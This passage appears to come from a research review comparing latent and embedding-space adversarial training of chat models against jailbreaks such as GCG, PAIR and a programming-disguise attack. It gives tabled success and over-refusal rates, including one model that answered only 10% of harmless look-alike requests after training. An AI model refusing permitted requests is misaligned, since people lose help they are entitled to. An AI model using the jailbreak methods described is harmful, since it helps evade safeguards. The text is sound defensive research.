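LAT gave almost no protection on password matching, while R2D2 gave nearly complete protection. Password-matching inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens change them far more than they change an email. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the added text is about as long as the original.

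This comparison may favour R2D2 because, based on the paper's appendix, its training attacks appear to come from the same 100 examples as the test. But Howe and colleagues evaluated on separate examples, and training on discrete attacks still made their password classifiers robust enough for Canale to measure the compute it took. Discrete training therefore probably does have an advantage on this task, though the size of that advantage is uncertain.

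Results for chat models are more encouraging. Coalson and Hong tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. One of these, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request until it works. The next table averages their results over the five models, and its last column shows how often the models answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

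| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Average of six attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.2% | 23.9% | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| CAT | 6.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% |

Training on embeddings and activations clearly made models more robust to GCG, even though the training never used altered text. It helped less against PAIR, which rewrites requests as ordinary sentences. On Llama2-7B, CAT even raised PAIR's success rate from 11% to 31%.

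Some of the improvement also came from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. After LAT, Llama2-7B answered only 10% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 72% before. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly against all six attacks, so attack success rates mean little without a measure of how often the model answers harmless requests. Coalson and Hong's method did better on that measure, but its average attack success rate was lower than LAT's by a margin small enough to be chance.

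The gap is larger under other attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested three chat models against attacks including GCG and one that disguises requests as programming tasks. Averaged over the three models, LAT cut the harmfulness score of the answers from 47.7 to 7.1 under GCG, but only from 23.9 to 20.6 under the programming attack. ReFAT did about as well against both.

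Chen and colleagues attribute this to training attacks that are too narrow. LAT usually searches for a perturbation that produces one fixed harmful answer, and ReFAT always removes the same direction, so training covers few of the ways the model can fail. Their method optimizes 512 perturbations together to change the model's later activations in different ways. It reduced the average score to 2.2 under GCG and 7.8 under the programming attack.

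The variety of the perturbations mattered more than their number. When Chen and colleagues trained one of the models on only the 64 most dissimilar perturbations, it was as robust as with all 512. The usual inner maximisation searches for a single worst perturbation per input. If real attacks cause several kinds of failure, a search that gets very close to one maximum can still miss the other kinds.

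Even when training takes little compute, testing whether it worked still requires attacks on real text. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project took about 5,200 GPU-hours, with roughly 6% used for training models and 80% for making jailbreaks. They left GCG out when choosing which version of each model to keep, because it was the attack that needed the most compute, and they tested the largest model against GCG on only half as many requests.
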